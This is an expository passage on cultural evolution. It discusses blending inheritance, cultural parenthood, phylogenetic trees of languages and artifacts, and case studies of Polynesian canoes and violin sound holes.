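Random choice of models is the fastest way to lose variation, and people seldom choose at random. Fisher showed that if two parents' traits have a correlation of r, averaging leaves a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, a variance of 16 falls to 12 and then 9, instead of 8 and 4. For n models, any two of which have the same correlation, the fraction is

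(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An apprentice who learns from five carvers in one workshop, where r is 0.5, helps preserve 60 percent of the variance instead of 20 percent.

Jenkin thought such matching too rare to prevent blending. Wimsatt replies that Jenkin can't have looked very closely at his own society. Many cultural traits are easy to see, which helps people seek out others like themselves. What they learn first also affects whom they listen to later. Someone who grows up believing in evolution and someone who grows up a creationist will trust different books and teachers.

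Unequal attention has a similar effect. Suppose a learner gives one hook 80 percent of the weight and each of four others 5 percent, for reasons unrelated to their barbs. The fraction of the variance that remains is the sum of the squared weights, or 65 percent. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith propose that learners give more weight to more successful variants, which would combine this effect with selection. They argue that this is a good way to learn but don't offer evidence that people do it.

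Separation between groups can preserve variation even when everyone averages what they learn from others in their group. If one village makes 2-millimetre barbs and an equally large one makes 10-millimetre barbs, and nobody learns from the other village, the overall variance stays at 16. Language may separate groups in this way. Discover's *Why culture is chunky and genes are creamy* describes a study of folk tales in which language differences impeded the spread of stories more than the spread of genes.

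But complete separation also prevents the two designs from competing. The villages' hooks then do not form one Darwinian population, just as hooks from six continents in a museum drawer do not. A little contact is better for selection. If one in twenty of the hooks that carvers study comes from the other village, the gap between the villages' averages shrinks from 8 millimetres to 7.2 after one round and 2.8 after ten. That may give people enough time to notice which hooks catch more fish.

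### Averaging lengths and combining parts

Many cultural variants cannot be averaged. A carver can make a barb halfway between two others, but there is nothing halfway between tying a knot and using glue. Wimsatt notes that for many cultural traits we don't know what blending would mean.

People can instead take separate parts from different sources. If a village has barbed hooks without bait notches and plain hooks with them, one carver might make a barbed hook with a notch, and another a plain hook without one. The village then has four designs instead of two, even if the shares of hooks with barbs and with notches stay the same. Ten such features, each present or absent, allow 1,024 designs. Language is an especially good example because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can recombine a limited stock of words into countless messages. Cultural learners also have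 more freedom than animals, which can't choose a different mate for each trait in their offspring. A carver can learn about barbs from one person and knots from another.

Some apparent blends are combinations. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith imagine someone who acts according to right-wing politics 70 percent of the time and left-wing politics the other 30. They call this adaptive blending if the person uses each approach where it works better, and random blending otherwise. A fisher who uses barbed hooks for large fish and plain ones for small fish is blending adaptively in this sense, but still has two distinct kinds of hook rather than one kind with shorter barbs.

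Combining parts can still break up a design that works well. A heavy barb may need a thick shank, so a carver who copies the barb from one hook and a thin shank from another may produce a hook that snaps. In such cases carvers may copy the parts faithfully but not the whole design, so selection might act more effectively on barbs and shanks than on complete hooks.

### What averaging costs

When learners do average, differences between individual models have less effect on the hooks they make. If one barb is 4 millimetres longer than the village average, a learner who averages it with a randomly chosen second hook will be expected to make a barb 2 millimetres longer than the village average. With five models, the expected difference is 0.8 millimetres. Averaging weakens heredity but doesn't eliminate it, so the hooks can still meet the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population, provided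 each model counts as a parent.

Selection can also change the average when inheritance blends. If learners in the village with equal numbers of 2- and 10-millimetre barbs choose long barbs as models three times as often as short ones, the average rises from 6 millimetres to 8. This happens whether each learner copies one hook or averages five, because averaging doesn't change the mean of the chosen models. Averaging does reduce the variation available for the next round, but selection can continue where many hooks differ and new differences keep appearing, as with the legs of Jenkin's hares.

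Blending is a greater threat to rare improvements. Suppose there are thousands of hooks with 4-millimetre barbs and one with a 10-millimetre barb. Learners choose the long-barbed hook twice as often as any other hook, and a barb with half the extra length has half the advantage. If each learner copies one hook exactly, the total extra length in the population doubles every round while long barbs are rare, from 6 millimetres to 12, 24 and 48. If each learner averages two hooks, the total goes from 6 to 12, 18 and 22.5, and never reaches 29. Many hooks then have slightly longer barbs, but none has enough of an advantage to spread much further.

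Jenkin's figures made the loss look worse than this. He assumed that each surviving animal had a hundred young, but since every animal has two parents, each survivor would have to be a parent of two hundred to keep the population stable. Under blending, an improvement therefore spreads thinly through the population rather than simply vanishing, and a later improvement can add to it if enough people make similar changes.

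This helps less when a partial improvement is useless. A 7-millimetre barb may hold fish better than a 4-millimetre one, but a notch cut to half its proper depth may not hold the bait at all. If learners average the depths of the notches they see, they can lose the notch in one round of copying, unless someone recognises the better hook and copies only that one.

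## Parents, lineages and family trees in culture

When a carver copies one hook, it is obvious which hook is the parent. But most carvers have handled hundreds of hooks before they make their own, and they couldn't say which ones shaped it. Averaging across many hooks reduces variation, and the lack of identifiable parents also threatens selection. If no particular new hooks are a hook's offspring, its fitness is undefined, so there is no relationship between barb length and fitness to call selection.

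In culture, there may be no parents to record. Nettle gives Godfrey-Smith's version of this point: "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all". This is a bigger problem than a missing record. Biologists seldom know the pedigree of a wild animal, but they know that it had one mother and one father.

Suppose a village has 100 hooks and carvers make 100 new ones, taking 1 percent of each new hook's shape from every old hook. All the old hooks then have the same influence on the new ones. They don't differ in fitness, however much their shapes vary, so selection cannot begin.

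Whether a behaviour has a parent can also depend on the rule that people use to choose it. Abrantes discusses three rules that Godfrey-Smith compared. Under the first, people imitate whichever of their neighbours' behaviours did best. Each new instance then has one parent, and a successful instance can become the ancestor of a branching tree. Under the second rule, people do whatever most of their neighbours do. If eight neighbours out of ten use plain hooks and a newcomer follows the majority, the newcomer would have chosen plain hooks even without any one of the eight, so none of them is the parent. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the first rule can support a Darwinian process among behaviours but the second cannot. Under the third rule, people work out which behaviour would have suited their circumstances best. They may arrive at a behaviour that none of their neighbours had tried, and it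 may have no parent.

### Influence that runs both ways

According to Nettle, we can ask about selection in a system only if it contains distinct individuals, connected by countable links that run only from ancestor to descendant. In conversation, the links often run both ways. In Nettle's example, A suggests an idea for a theory to B, who writes a draft and sends it back. A reads the draft, realises that the theory needs revising and says so in an email. B agrees and presents a different version in a talk. Each has influenced the other, so neither is the ancestor.

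Modelers of cultural inheritance usually avoid this problem by assuming that people acquire each trait only once. That is nearly true of the sounds that distinguish words in a language, which children learn early and without discussion. It is much less true of skills and political opinions, which people keep revising as they interact. Creole languages may combine both patterns. Their speakers can inherit the vocabulary and the sounds, but according to Nettle they develop the forms of words through repeated attempts to understand each other.

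One way to work out who is whose cultural parent is to treat a person as a new individual after every change of mind. In *What is cultural evolution like?*, Nettle applies this to his long scientific collaboration with Melissa Bateson. The Bateson of 2017 is a descendant of the Nettle of 2016, who is a descendant of the Bateson of 2015, so Bateson is one of her own cultural grandparents. This is not contradictory, but it soon becomes unmanageable. Some earlier Batesons are still having offspring, because people still read articles she wrote twenty years ago, whatever she believes now.

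It is simpler to treat performances of a song as the individuals, rather than the people who perform it. The links can then run only one way, since a later performance cannot affect an earlier one, and a performance's fitness is its total influence on later performances. Similarly, if the individuals are drafts of the two authors' theory, the second draft is descended from the first, whoever wrote it. There is no selection among the drafts if each leads to exactly one other, but there could be if people used some drafts as a starting point more often than others.

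Nettle only partly accepts this repair. If a singer has heard a song from everyone in the village, the performance again has too many parents. Films, world events and factory noises may also have influenced it, and none of these is a performance of a song.

The second difficulty is less serious than the first, because something can affect offspring without being a parent. A poor harvest, for example, can stunt a child's growth. Parents must be of broadly the same kind as their offspring, so a factory noise that gives a singer a new rhythm is a source of variation rather than a parent. In the Price equation, its effect belongs in the transmission term. Restricting parenthood in this way makes it possible to count a performance's offspring, although selection may then explain less of the change.

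The repair also makes people the environment in which songs reproduce, rather than the ones who inherit culture, and their tastes affect which songs do well. Nettle therefore thinks that anyone who adopts the repair should stop saying that humans have a second system of inheritance alongside their genes. But that claim is part of the view that people form the population, so giving it up doesn't affect whether songs form one.

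### Parenthood by degrees

Writing with colleagues, Dennett suggests adding the number of parents to Godfrey-Smith's measures, as another way populations can differ. He doesn't regard having several parents as a defect. The three utterances that teach a child a word count as parents of the child's version because its form depends on theirs. If the speakers had all mispronounced the word, the child would have learned the mispronunciation.

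This suggests testing any supposed parent by asking how different the offspring would have been if that parent alone had been different. Someone who has met a rare word only once, from a colleague who mispronounces it, will probably mispronounce it too. But a child hears a common word thousands of times, so one odd utterance makes almost no difference. The offspring's dependence on a supposed parent can therefore range from complete to practically none.

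Nettle's essay notes that the Price equation can be extended to parenthood of this kind. A thing's fitness is then its average strength of influence on the members of the next generation. Suppose the carvers who drew equally on all 100 hooks now give 10 percent of the weight to the chief's hook, and the other 99 hooks share the remaining 90 percent equally. The chief's barb is 14 millimetres long and all the others are 4, so the old average is 4.1. Each new barb will measure

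0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 millimetres

The chief's hook has eleven times the influence of any other hook, and in the equation, the whole rise of 0.9 millimetres is due to selection. Fitness can therefore be meaningful even when there are 100 parents.

However, it does get rid of lineages. Each new hook has the same 100 parents in the same proportions, so none takes after a particular parent. We also can't check whether hooks resemble their parents more than unrelated hooks, because this village has no unrelated hooks. Degrees of parenthood can make the calculation work in such a case without producing anything like a paradigm Darwinian population. Degrees are more useful where each new item draws mainly on a few earlier ones.

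Even then, the strengths of influence are hard to measure and differ from trait to trait. Nettle learned playground games from other children and science from teachers, so a person has a separate cultural fitness for each trait. Unlike animals inheriting genes, people can also keep looking for models until they find one they like, so the number of parents depends on what the parents are like. Measured fitness may also depend on when one counts. A populist policy might win over many people at first hearing and lose most of them once they have argued about it. Its fitness is high if one counts converts and much lower if one counts those who still support it a year later.

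### Working out descent from resemblance

Where nobody recorded who learned from whom, researchers can try to reconstruct it from the similarities that remain. Biologists infer the ancestry of species in a similar way, by building family trees, or phylogenies. Gray, Greenhill and Ross recommend the same methods for culture in *The Pleasures and Perils of Darwinizing Culture (with phylogenies)*, partly because these methods don't require anything like memes.

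Suppose four villages make hooks with the following features:

| Feature | Village A | Village B | Village C | Village D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barb | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bait notch | yes | yes | no | no |
| Red binding | yes | no | yes | no |

One common method, maximum parsimony, selects the tree that requires the fewest changes. If A and B are on one branch and C and D on another, the barb and the notch need only one change each, between the two branches, and the red binding needs two, for a total of four. Grouping A with C would require five changes and grouping A with D would require six, so the method selects the first tree.

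The retention index measures how well the features fit the chosen tree:

retention index = (g − s) / (g − m)

Here s is the number of changes on that tree, m is the fewest the features could need if each had the tree that fits it best, and g is the most they could need. Each of these three features needs at least one change and at most two, so m is 3 and g is 6. The index is (6 − 4) / (6 − 3), or 0.67. It would be 1 if every feature fitted the tree perfectly and 0 if they all fitted as badly as possible.

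A score of 0.67 doesn't show what happened to the red binding. Village C may have borrowed it from A or invented it independently, or all four villages may once have used it before B and D gave it up. High scores can also be easy to get when there are few features. If the barb were the only feature, the index would be 1 whatever the villages' history, because some tree always fits a single feature.

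The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that trees were the wrong model for cultural history. He argued that species stay separate once they have split, whereas an artisan may need only five minutes with another people's wheel or snowshoe to adopt the invention. Gray and colleagues reply that Gould overstated how separate species stay. They cite an analysis of 190 genomes of bacteria and other simple cells, which found that genes had crossed between lineages in at least two thirds of more than 57,000 gene families. A survey of hybrids found that at least 10 percent of the animal species and 25 percent of the plant species it reviewed form them.

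In 2006 Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani measured how well 21 biological data sets and 21 cultural ones fitted a tree. They used the retention index and a related measure, the consistency index, which is m / s, or 0.75 for the four villages. Gray and colleagues report that Collard's team found no evidence that the cultural data fitted a tree any less well than the biological data.

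This is a good answer to Gould's claim that cultural and biological histories have completely different shapes, but it is weaker evidence that the cultural similarities came from descent. Gray and colleagues point out that neither index shows why a feature fits badly, and a good fit can also mislead. If villages borrow mostly from their nearest neighbours, and those are usually the villages they split from most recently, borrowing can produce much the same pattern as inheritance.

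A better check is to try the tree-building methods on traditions whose history is already known. Matthew Spencer and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to copy a text, some from the original and some from other people's copies. The methods recovered much of the true pedigree. But the researchers did not examine copies with more than one source, and Christian scribes who translated the New Testament often worked from several manuscripts.

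Gray and a colleague also built a tree of football-type sports from features such as scrums and fullbacks. The tree matched the true history better than chance would explain, but it misplaced Canadian football, which descends from the ancestor of rugby but has since taken so much from American football that the two now look closely related.

### Cornets and psalteries

Niles Eldredge, another palaeontologist, has for decades collected cornets, which are brass instruments similar to trumpets. *Cornets* (2013) describes how Eldredge first drew a family tree of 36 of them, using 17 features of their design. It looked more like a bush, with bursts of change in which the same feature appeared in many lines. Eldredge's explanation was that an innovation in one line can pass immediately to others, and even to earlier parts of those lines, for example if a maker revived an old model and gave it a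 modern valve.

In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. Gray and colleagues counted 23 places in it where a lineage splits and 11 where a feature crosses from one lineage to another. A tree would therefore leave out nearly a third of these events.

The exact number of crossings depends on an unusual procedure. Tëmkin and Eldredge built two trees by different methods, used another program to suggest links between branches, and kept only the links supported by at least one feature in the shortest trees. According to *Cornets*, it is doubtful that anyone else could repeat this. The same paper presented the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked instrument similar to a zither, as a tree, but a later analysis treated it as a network too. A published tree may therefore show only that its makers used a method that always produces trees.

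Gray and colleagues think cornets are a poor guide to culture in general, because many of the changes in cornets look like a new model replacing an old one, without a lineage dividing. They also think ancient rituals and codified practices may leave less room for borrowing than brass instruments made between 1825 and 2004. Both points are reasonable, and we can't tell from one instrument how common borrowing is in culture.

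Borrowing doesn't prevent cornets from forming a Darwinian population. A cornet that takes its valves from one model and its tubing from another has two parents, just as a person does. The pedigree of individuals in any sexually reproducing species is a network, because every child joins two lines of descent. The trees that biologists draw show descent among whole species. To measure fitness, we need a new cornet's sources to be few enough to identify. We can't get fitness values from the diagram, though, because its instruments were chosen to represent the range of designs. Counting the lines that leave one of them doesn't show how many cornets rival makers modelled on it.

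Later methods let researchers look for crossings between lineages before assuming a tree. One, NeighborNet, draws a box wherever the data support two incompatible groupings. David Bryant and colleagues applied it to the basic vocabulary of Indo-European languages and found a strongly tree-like pattern with some areas of conflict. One of these was Sranan, a creole that enslaved Africans developed in Surinam. Part of its vocabulary groups it with English and part with Dutch. The English made Surinam a colony in 1651, and Dutch became the official language there in 1667.

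Simulation studies have reached different conclusions about how much borrowing makes a tree unreliable. In one study, estimates of a language family's age became seriously wrong only when languages borrowed more than 20 percent of their traits every thousand years. In another, 20 percent borrowing between just two languages, late in their history, was enough to distort the tree. Gray and colleagues note that the studies used different methods and measured different things. Trees of stone tools can't be checked against written history, and most researchers have built them using parsimony and features that are either present or absent. Matzig (2024), in *A macroevolutionary analysis of European Late Upper Palaeolithic stone tool shape*, instead uses newer statistical methods that can work with continuous measurements.

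### Trees of languages and trees of words

A language and its words can have different family trees. Gray and colleagues give the example of the English word "three", which English inherited from its Germanic ancestor. "Animal" came into English from French and displaced a Germanic word, so a tree based on words for animals would put English in the wrong place. Researchers can reconcile the two histories by drawing the word tree inside the language tree and adding one borrowing and two losses. Tehrani, Collard and Shennan, in *The Cophylogeny of Populations and Cultures*, similarly compare the histories of Iranian tribes with those of their craft traditions and find that the two do not always match.

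So one can't tell from the shape of a whole culture how its small parts reproduce. Godfrey-Smith made this point in 2012, and Nettle agrees that the comparison with genes might fail for individual learning and still be useful for the history of languages. In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three levels of description. The finest covers individual minds, conversations and the making of particular artifacts. The middle level covers changes within one society, such as the spread of a new bow. The coarsest covers whole cultures splitting or dying out.

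In a hypothetical valley, everyone's accent is an average of all the accents around them, so no utterance has an identifiable parent. Now and then a group leaves to settle another valley and loses touch with the first. Each valley's accent slowly drifts in its own direction, and later groups leave from the new valleys in turn. After a few centuries the accents will form a clear tree, even though the utterances never formed a good Darwinian population.

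The reverse can also happen. In a busy port, sailors might learn each song accurately from one other sailor, who could come from any ship. Every performance then has a single parent, and songs that more sailors want to learn leave more copies, so the songs are close to an ideal Darwinian population. But the ships' repertoires don't form a tree, because songs keep passing between ships.

The same learning rule can have opposite effects at different levels. When learners copy the majority, the behaviour they acquire has no single parent. Abrantes argues that copying the majority also makes the members of a group more alike and keeps groups different, which gives selection between groups more variation to act on.

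The levels aren't completely independent, though. Godfrey-Smith thinks many kinds of individual learning are compatible with selection at the middle level, including cycles in which a tale alternates between memory and speech. But if people are clever enough to choose and improve designs for themselves, good designs can recur and accumulate without imitation and selection, which makes the case for selection at the middle level much weaker.

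Even a perfect family tree of languages would not show that languages themselves evolve by natural selection. It would identify parents and offspring, so one could count each language's daughters, but natural selection also requires that some languages have more daughters partly because of their own features. Jared Diamond and Peter Bellwood argue that farming explains the spread of fifteen major language families, including Indo-European and Bantu. If they are right, these languages left many descendants because their speakers grew crops and needed land. Godfrey-Smith's S, which measures how much differences in reproductive success depend on intrinsic features, would then be low.

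Trees can still provide clues about the finer levels. Mark Pagel and colleagues used trees of 87 Indo-European languages to estimate how quickly new words replace old ones for each of a range of meanings. The rates differed about a hundredfold. Words for "two", "tongue" and "night" were among the most stable, and words for "dirty" and "guts" among the least. Frequently used words change more slowly, and frequency and part of speech together accounted for about half the variation in the rates.

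Pagel and colleagues offer two explanations for why common words change slowly. People may remember and reproduce common words more accurately than rare ones, in which case common words have a higher H. Or people may make as many mistakes with common words as with rare ones, but others are less likely to adopt those mistakes, which would be selection against them. Both would produce the same slow change on the tree, so telling them apart requires evidence from speakers, such as how often they get a common word wrong and how often anyone copies the error.

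## Tools and designs: what it is that reproduces

When one person says a word, listeners can pick it up and say it themselves. Hammers are made by smiths and factories rather than by other hammers, and most wear out without anyone copying them. If tools form a Darwinian population, what reproduces might be the individual tool, its design, the maker's know-how or a component.

| Candidate | Parent | Offspring | Death |
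|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | A hammer that a smith copies | The smith's new hammer | The hammer breaks, or someone melts it down |
| Design | An earlier pattern | A pattern that someone derives from it | No drawing, example or memory of it remains |
| Know-how | A master's skill | An apprentice's skill | The person dies or forgets |
| Component | A wedge that holds a hammer's head in place | A wedge that someone copies from it for another tool | The wedge breaks |

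Single objects are the easiest to count, but repairs make counting harder. If a hammer gets a new handle one year and a new head the next, it is unclear whether it is still the same hammer. A smith who bends a nail into a hook may also be reshaping an old object instead of making a new one. A prion likewise only refolds a protein that already exists, which is why Godfrey-Smith calls prions "very dubious" cases of reproduction in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The biggest problem with saying that hammers reproduce is that many makers never look at a finished hammer.

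Designs avoid that problem but are hard to count. If ten smiths copy a design perfectly, there is still only one design, but if each of them changes it slightly, there are eleven. A design would then have offspring only when people copied it badly. It makes more sense to count the drawings, moulds and files that carry the design. A drawing that ten workshops copy has ten offspring, however accurate the copies are, and it can have more long after the last hammer of that design is gone. Viruses are similar. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* points out that every living cell comes from earlier cells in an unbroken physical line, while a virus needs only the information in its genome to continue.

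Know-how seems a good candidate for what reproduces when one person makes the whole tool. In a factory, though, the steelmaker, the toolmaker and the machine operator may each know only part of the process, so nobody has a complete skill to pass on. A smith can also recover a lost technique by studying an old hammer, which makes an object one of the skill's ancestors. This could still be reproduction if the hammer's features affect the skill that someone learns from it. Hammers and skills would then alternate, as remembered and spoken tales do.

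Components are often easier to trace than whole tools, because makers can use the same wedge in hammers, axes and hoes. But how often a component is copied also depends on the parts it is combined with. An excellent wedge may leave few copies because it came in a hammer with a brittle head. Components may also have components of their own, so there is no natural point at which to stop dividing a tool.

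### Viruses and factories

Tools might reproduce with outside help, as HIV does. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A cell is a simple reproducer because it contains its own reproductive machinery, though it needs food and suitable conditions. A human being is a collective reproducer, made up of cells that also reproduce. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. The chapter applies the usual conditions for selection to all three kinds, and to artifacts and ideas.

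HIV is an example of scaffolded reproduction. The virus carries its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, a DNA copy of these genes enters the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes the copy back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. If the original virus had a small change in its sequence, the new ones will usually have it too. The cell carries out nearly all the steps, but the virus determines which variant it produces. *Gender as a historical kind* describes copies of *War and Peace* as a cultural case, since one copy can lead to another without passing on any paper.

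A factory resembles the host cell in some ways. *Constructor theory of life* argues that accurate self-reproduction requires a recipe and a general-purpose constructor that carries it out blindly. A casting machine fits this description. With a different mould, it will produce a different hammer, whether or not the change is an improvement. The recipe does not have to cover everything. A builder can leave some of the work to gravity, and cells likewise rely on processes that happen by themselves.

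The counterpart of the virus is harder to identify. Denting a finished hammer doesn't affect the next one the factory makes, but denting the mould leaves a matching bump on every later hammer. So the hammers get their features from the mould, but the mould is not their parent, because a parent must be of broadly the same kind as its offspring. A mould has offspring only if someone makes another mould from it or from one of its hammers, so a factory could make a million hammers without any reproduction.

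If red-handled hammers sell well, managers may respond to the sales report by ordering more of them, but the new hammers come from the same mould as before. This process is closer to trial-and-error learning than to reproduction.

One could instead see the million hammers as parts of a single growing thing, as the biologist Daniel Janzen saw dandelions, which can produce seeds without sex. He counted all the genetically identical plants from one fertilisation as a single scattered individual, like a tree with no trunk. Godfrey-Smith objects that on this view a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, although bacteria clearly evolve. Genetic sameness is therefore no reason to deny that things have reproduced. The problem with the hammers is that they have no descendants, much like an animal's body cells outside the line that produces eggs and sperm.

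When a smith copies a finished hammer, that hammer can be a parent, and its peculiarities can pass to the new one. The smith doesn't copy blindly, though, and will probably leave out a dent. Hammers can therefore reproduce in a workshop even if the copies are imperfect. A factory can make nearly identical hammers without reproduction, because it doesn't copy them from one another.

### Copies, plans and revisions

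The most direct way to copy an object is to use it as a template. A metalworker can press a bronze hammerhead into wet sand, take it out and pour metal into the hollow. Sterelny, in Dennett and colleagues, argues that copying directly from a structure must be simpler than copying from a representation of it. The metalworker doesn't have to measure the hammerhead or understand its shape, and the casting reproduces accidental improvements as well as flaws.

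When carvers copy one hook from another, errors build up. Working from a plan prevents this. If a maker works from the same drawing every time, the 25th hammer will be as accurate as the first. However, any accidental improvement is also lost with the hammer that has it, unless someone notices it and changes the drawing.

When an engineer revises a plan, the old plan is plausibly the parent of the new one. But if the new plan replaces the old, the plans have not multiplied. Godfrey-Smith makes this point in *Individuals* about metamorphosis, in which one "parent" can have only one "offspring". Fitness can then differ only if some lineages end, which shrinks the population.

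As with drafts of a theory, selection among plans is possible if some plans are the starting point for more new plans than others. For instance, if two of three manufacturers abandon their own plans and all three start from the third manufacturer's, that plan has three offspring and the others have none. Each engineer still improves the chosen plan on purpose, however.

### Ancestors by descent and by combination

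The historian George Basalla made the best-known case for technological evolution in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argues that every new artifact is based on an older one, even when legend credits it to a lone genius. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 had a forerunner in a roller device long used in India to clean cotton. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 had a rocking beam like that of a steam engine. Inventors also produce far more variety than people need, and economic, military and cultural pressures affect which inventions survive.

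On this account, artifacts have ancestors of roughly their own kind, and historians can trace the chain from one object to the next. As with family trees of languages, this is good evidence for descent with modification but weaker evidence for selection. For example, Henry's motor could have come from a steam engine even if no other steam engine had inspired a later invention.

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that technologies consist of parts that are themselves technologies, and that inventors create new ones by combining existing parts to serve a purpose. The inventors of the jet engine, for example, combined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine to exploit a different principle from the piston engine's. Nobody could have arrived at the jet engine by making small changes to piston engines.

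Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested part of this idea in a 2006 computer simulation. It began with a very simple logic circuit, joined circuits at random, and kept any combination that met a need on a list, for use as a part in later circuits. The simulation eventually produced complicated circuits, but only after producing the simpler ones they were built from. Because the combinations were random, complex technology can accumulate in this way without an inventor's foresight, although real inventors seldom join parts at random.

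An artifact made by combining earlier ones has many ancestors, most of them unlike it. A compressor is part of a jet engine but too unlike the whole engine to be its parent, though it can be the parent of the compressor in another engine. Arthur's account therefore suggests looking for Darwinian populations among components, even where whole machines have no clear parents.

Growers propagate Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, from cuttings, and a mutation affects only the outermost of the three cell layers at its growing tips. As Godfrey-Smith explains in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, an outer cell in a French vine is more closely related to an outer cell in a New Zealand vine than to the inner cell beside it. Likewise, a screw in a clock may be more closely related to a screw in a rifle than to the gear next to it. But a cutting takes all three layers together, while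 an engineer can keep the screw and replace the gear.

### What selection adds to the history of technology

Lewens doubts that selection models explain much about technology. According to Houkes, the objection to Basalla's account is that it amounts to rejecting the "Great Man" view of invention, which no historian of technology now defends. Historians would then learn little new from even a correct evolutionary account. Houkes takes the underlying test from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who asks whether social scientists are already good at working out how individual choices add up across a population. If they are, a formal model might not correct any of their explanations.

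Lewens also argues that the most successful work in this field relies on population thinking, which explains what happens to a group by how its members vary and interact. Such explanations need not involve selection among artifacts. For example, new products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. In 1969, Frank Bass explained this curve by dividing buyers into innovators, who try new things, and imitators, who follow other buyers. His explanation depends on differences among buyers and doesn't require products to reproduce.

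Houkes replies that this leaves out the most interesting question, which is whether selection helps tools such as arrowheads improve beyond what any one inventor could achieve. He grants that the answer may be no, and he is willing to call the process a special kind of cultural selection if others want to keep "natural selection" for organisms.

Lewens's criticism seems right about accounts that merely redescribe history in evolutionary terms. But it does not rule out studies like those of canoes and violins, in which researchers made measurements that historians would not otherwise have made.

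### Polynesian canoes

The French philosopher Alain wrote in 1908 that "every boat is copied from another boat". A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, which amounts to a kind of selection by the sea. In *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, Rogers and Ehrlich (2008) looked for signs of such selection in canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji, using a survey published in the 1930s that drew on early explorers' accounts and museum pieces.

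They recorded which of 134 features each island group had. Of these, 96 were functional, such as the way builders attached an outrigger, and 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. They calculated the distance between each pair of island groups by dividing the number of features that only one of the two had by the number that at least one of them had. If two groups share six features and each has two that the other lacks, the distance is 4/10, or 0.4.

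The island groups differed less in functional features than in symbolic ones. A simple statistical test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about one in 76 million. But that test treats all 55 pairs of island groups as independent, although each group appears in ten of them. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the functional and symbolic labels at random, so that any 96 features could count as functional, and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. Only 56 of the shuffled results were as extreme as the real one. This is much weaker evidence than the first test suggested, but it is still good evidence of a difference.

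Since the canoes had a common origin, Rogers and Ehrlich concluded that functional features had changed more slowly. They suggest that selection removed harmful changes, as it does in important genes. Long voyages were dangerous, with a death rate of around half in some simulations. But Rogers and Ehrlich had predicted only that the two rates would differ, and would have taken faster functional change as a sign of selection too. The comparison also can't show whether something slowed the functional changes or sped up the symbolic ones. Islanders may have kept inventing new decorations to distinguish themselves from their neighbours.

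The data also cannot distinguish selection among canoes from careful building. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that people would have tried to keep designs that worked. The islands could have ended up with similar hulls mainly because canoes with dangerous changes sank, or mainly because builders rarely made such changes in the first place. Telling these explanations apart would require finding the failed designs, but the survey describes the canoes that people were still using or had preserved.

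Borrowing is another possible explanation. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, found signs of both migration and exchange between the islands. If islanders borrowed a neighbour's outrigger more readily than a neighbour's figurehead, functional features would be more alike across islands than decorative ones, even if builders changed both equally often.

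It is also unclear whether selection acted on people or on canoes. If a canoe sinks and its builder drowns with the rest of the crew, the design becomes rarer because people who knew it died. That is selection among people with different cultures. If the crew swim home and copy another canoe, it is selection among canoes. The distances between islands are the same in both cases.

### The sound holes of violins

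Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin and its ancestors*, came closer to examining the source of new variants. They first worked out how the shape of a violin's sound holes affects its loudness at its lowest resonance. Most of the air moves near the edge of a hole, so a long, thin hole makes the violin louder at that resonance than a round one of the same area. Between the 10th and 17th centuries, makers changed from round holes to the violin's f-shaped ones. For a fixed area, this change tripled the length of the edge and roughly doubled the power at that resonance.

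The team then used measurements of 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, Italy. From about 1560 to 1745, the f-holes became about 30 percent longer, which accounts for most of an estimated 60 percent rise in power. The bodies also became larger, which kept the pitch of the resonance within about a semitone.

To see whether copying errors could have supplied the changes, Nia and colleagues calculated how fast f-holes could lengthen if makers never planned to lengthen them. Suppose that makers always take the most extreme of their latest N violins as the next model. The greatest expected rate of change is then

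E = (M_N − m) / T

where m is the average length of the holes, M_N is the expected length of the longest among N violins, and T is the time between generations. This is the selection term of the Price equation for the case where only one violin gets copied.

If copying errors are typically 1 millimetre, the longer hole in a pair of violins will exceed the mean by about 0.56 millimetres on average. Nia and colleagues assumed a generation of a tenth of a year, so the limit in this example would be 5.6 millimetres a year. A 65-millimetre hole that grows by 30 percent in two centuries lengthens by only about 0.1 millimetres a year. In the real data, every rate up to 1745 was at most a tenth of the limit for two violins. "We think these changes are still within the possibility of natural mutation," said Nicholas Makris, who led the research, in MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*.

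The method did detect two planned changes. Félix Savart and François Chanot, scientists rather than professional violin makers, introduced very different sound holes in the 1810s. These changes were far too large to be copying errors. The new holes produced about 23 and 17 percent less power than the classical ones, and neither design caught on.

A method that detects drastic redesign can miss gradual changes. A maker who deliberately lengthened the holes by a tenth of a millimetre each year would stay far below the limit. Nia and colleagues accept that small planned changes could have produced the same trend. Their result shows only that copying errors and selection would have been enough to produce it.

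The limit also depends heavily on the length of a generation. If a workshop adopted a new model only once every ten years, the limit in the example would fall to 0.056 millimetres a year, less than the observed trend. The workshop would then have more violins to choose from, which would raise the limit again, but how much would depend on how many of them the maker considered.

It is also uncertain whether one violin was the model for the next. Some of Stradivari's wooden moulds and paper patterns still exist. If he used a pattern to place and cut the holes, an accidentally long hole in one violin would not affect the next unless he changed the pattern, and he might well have done that on purpose. To distinguish selection from purposeful improvement, researchers would need to match individual violins with their models. Copying errors should make some holes longer than the model's and others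 shorter, while deliberate lengthening should make most of them longer.

### Where finished objects have descendants

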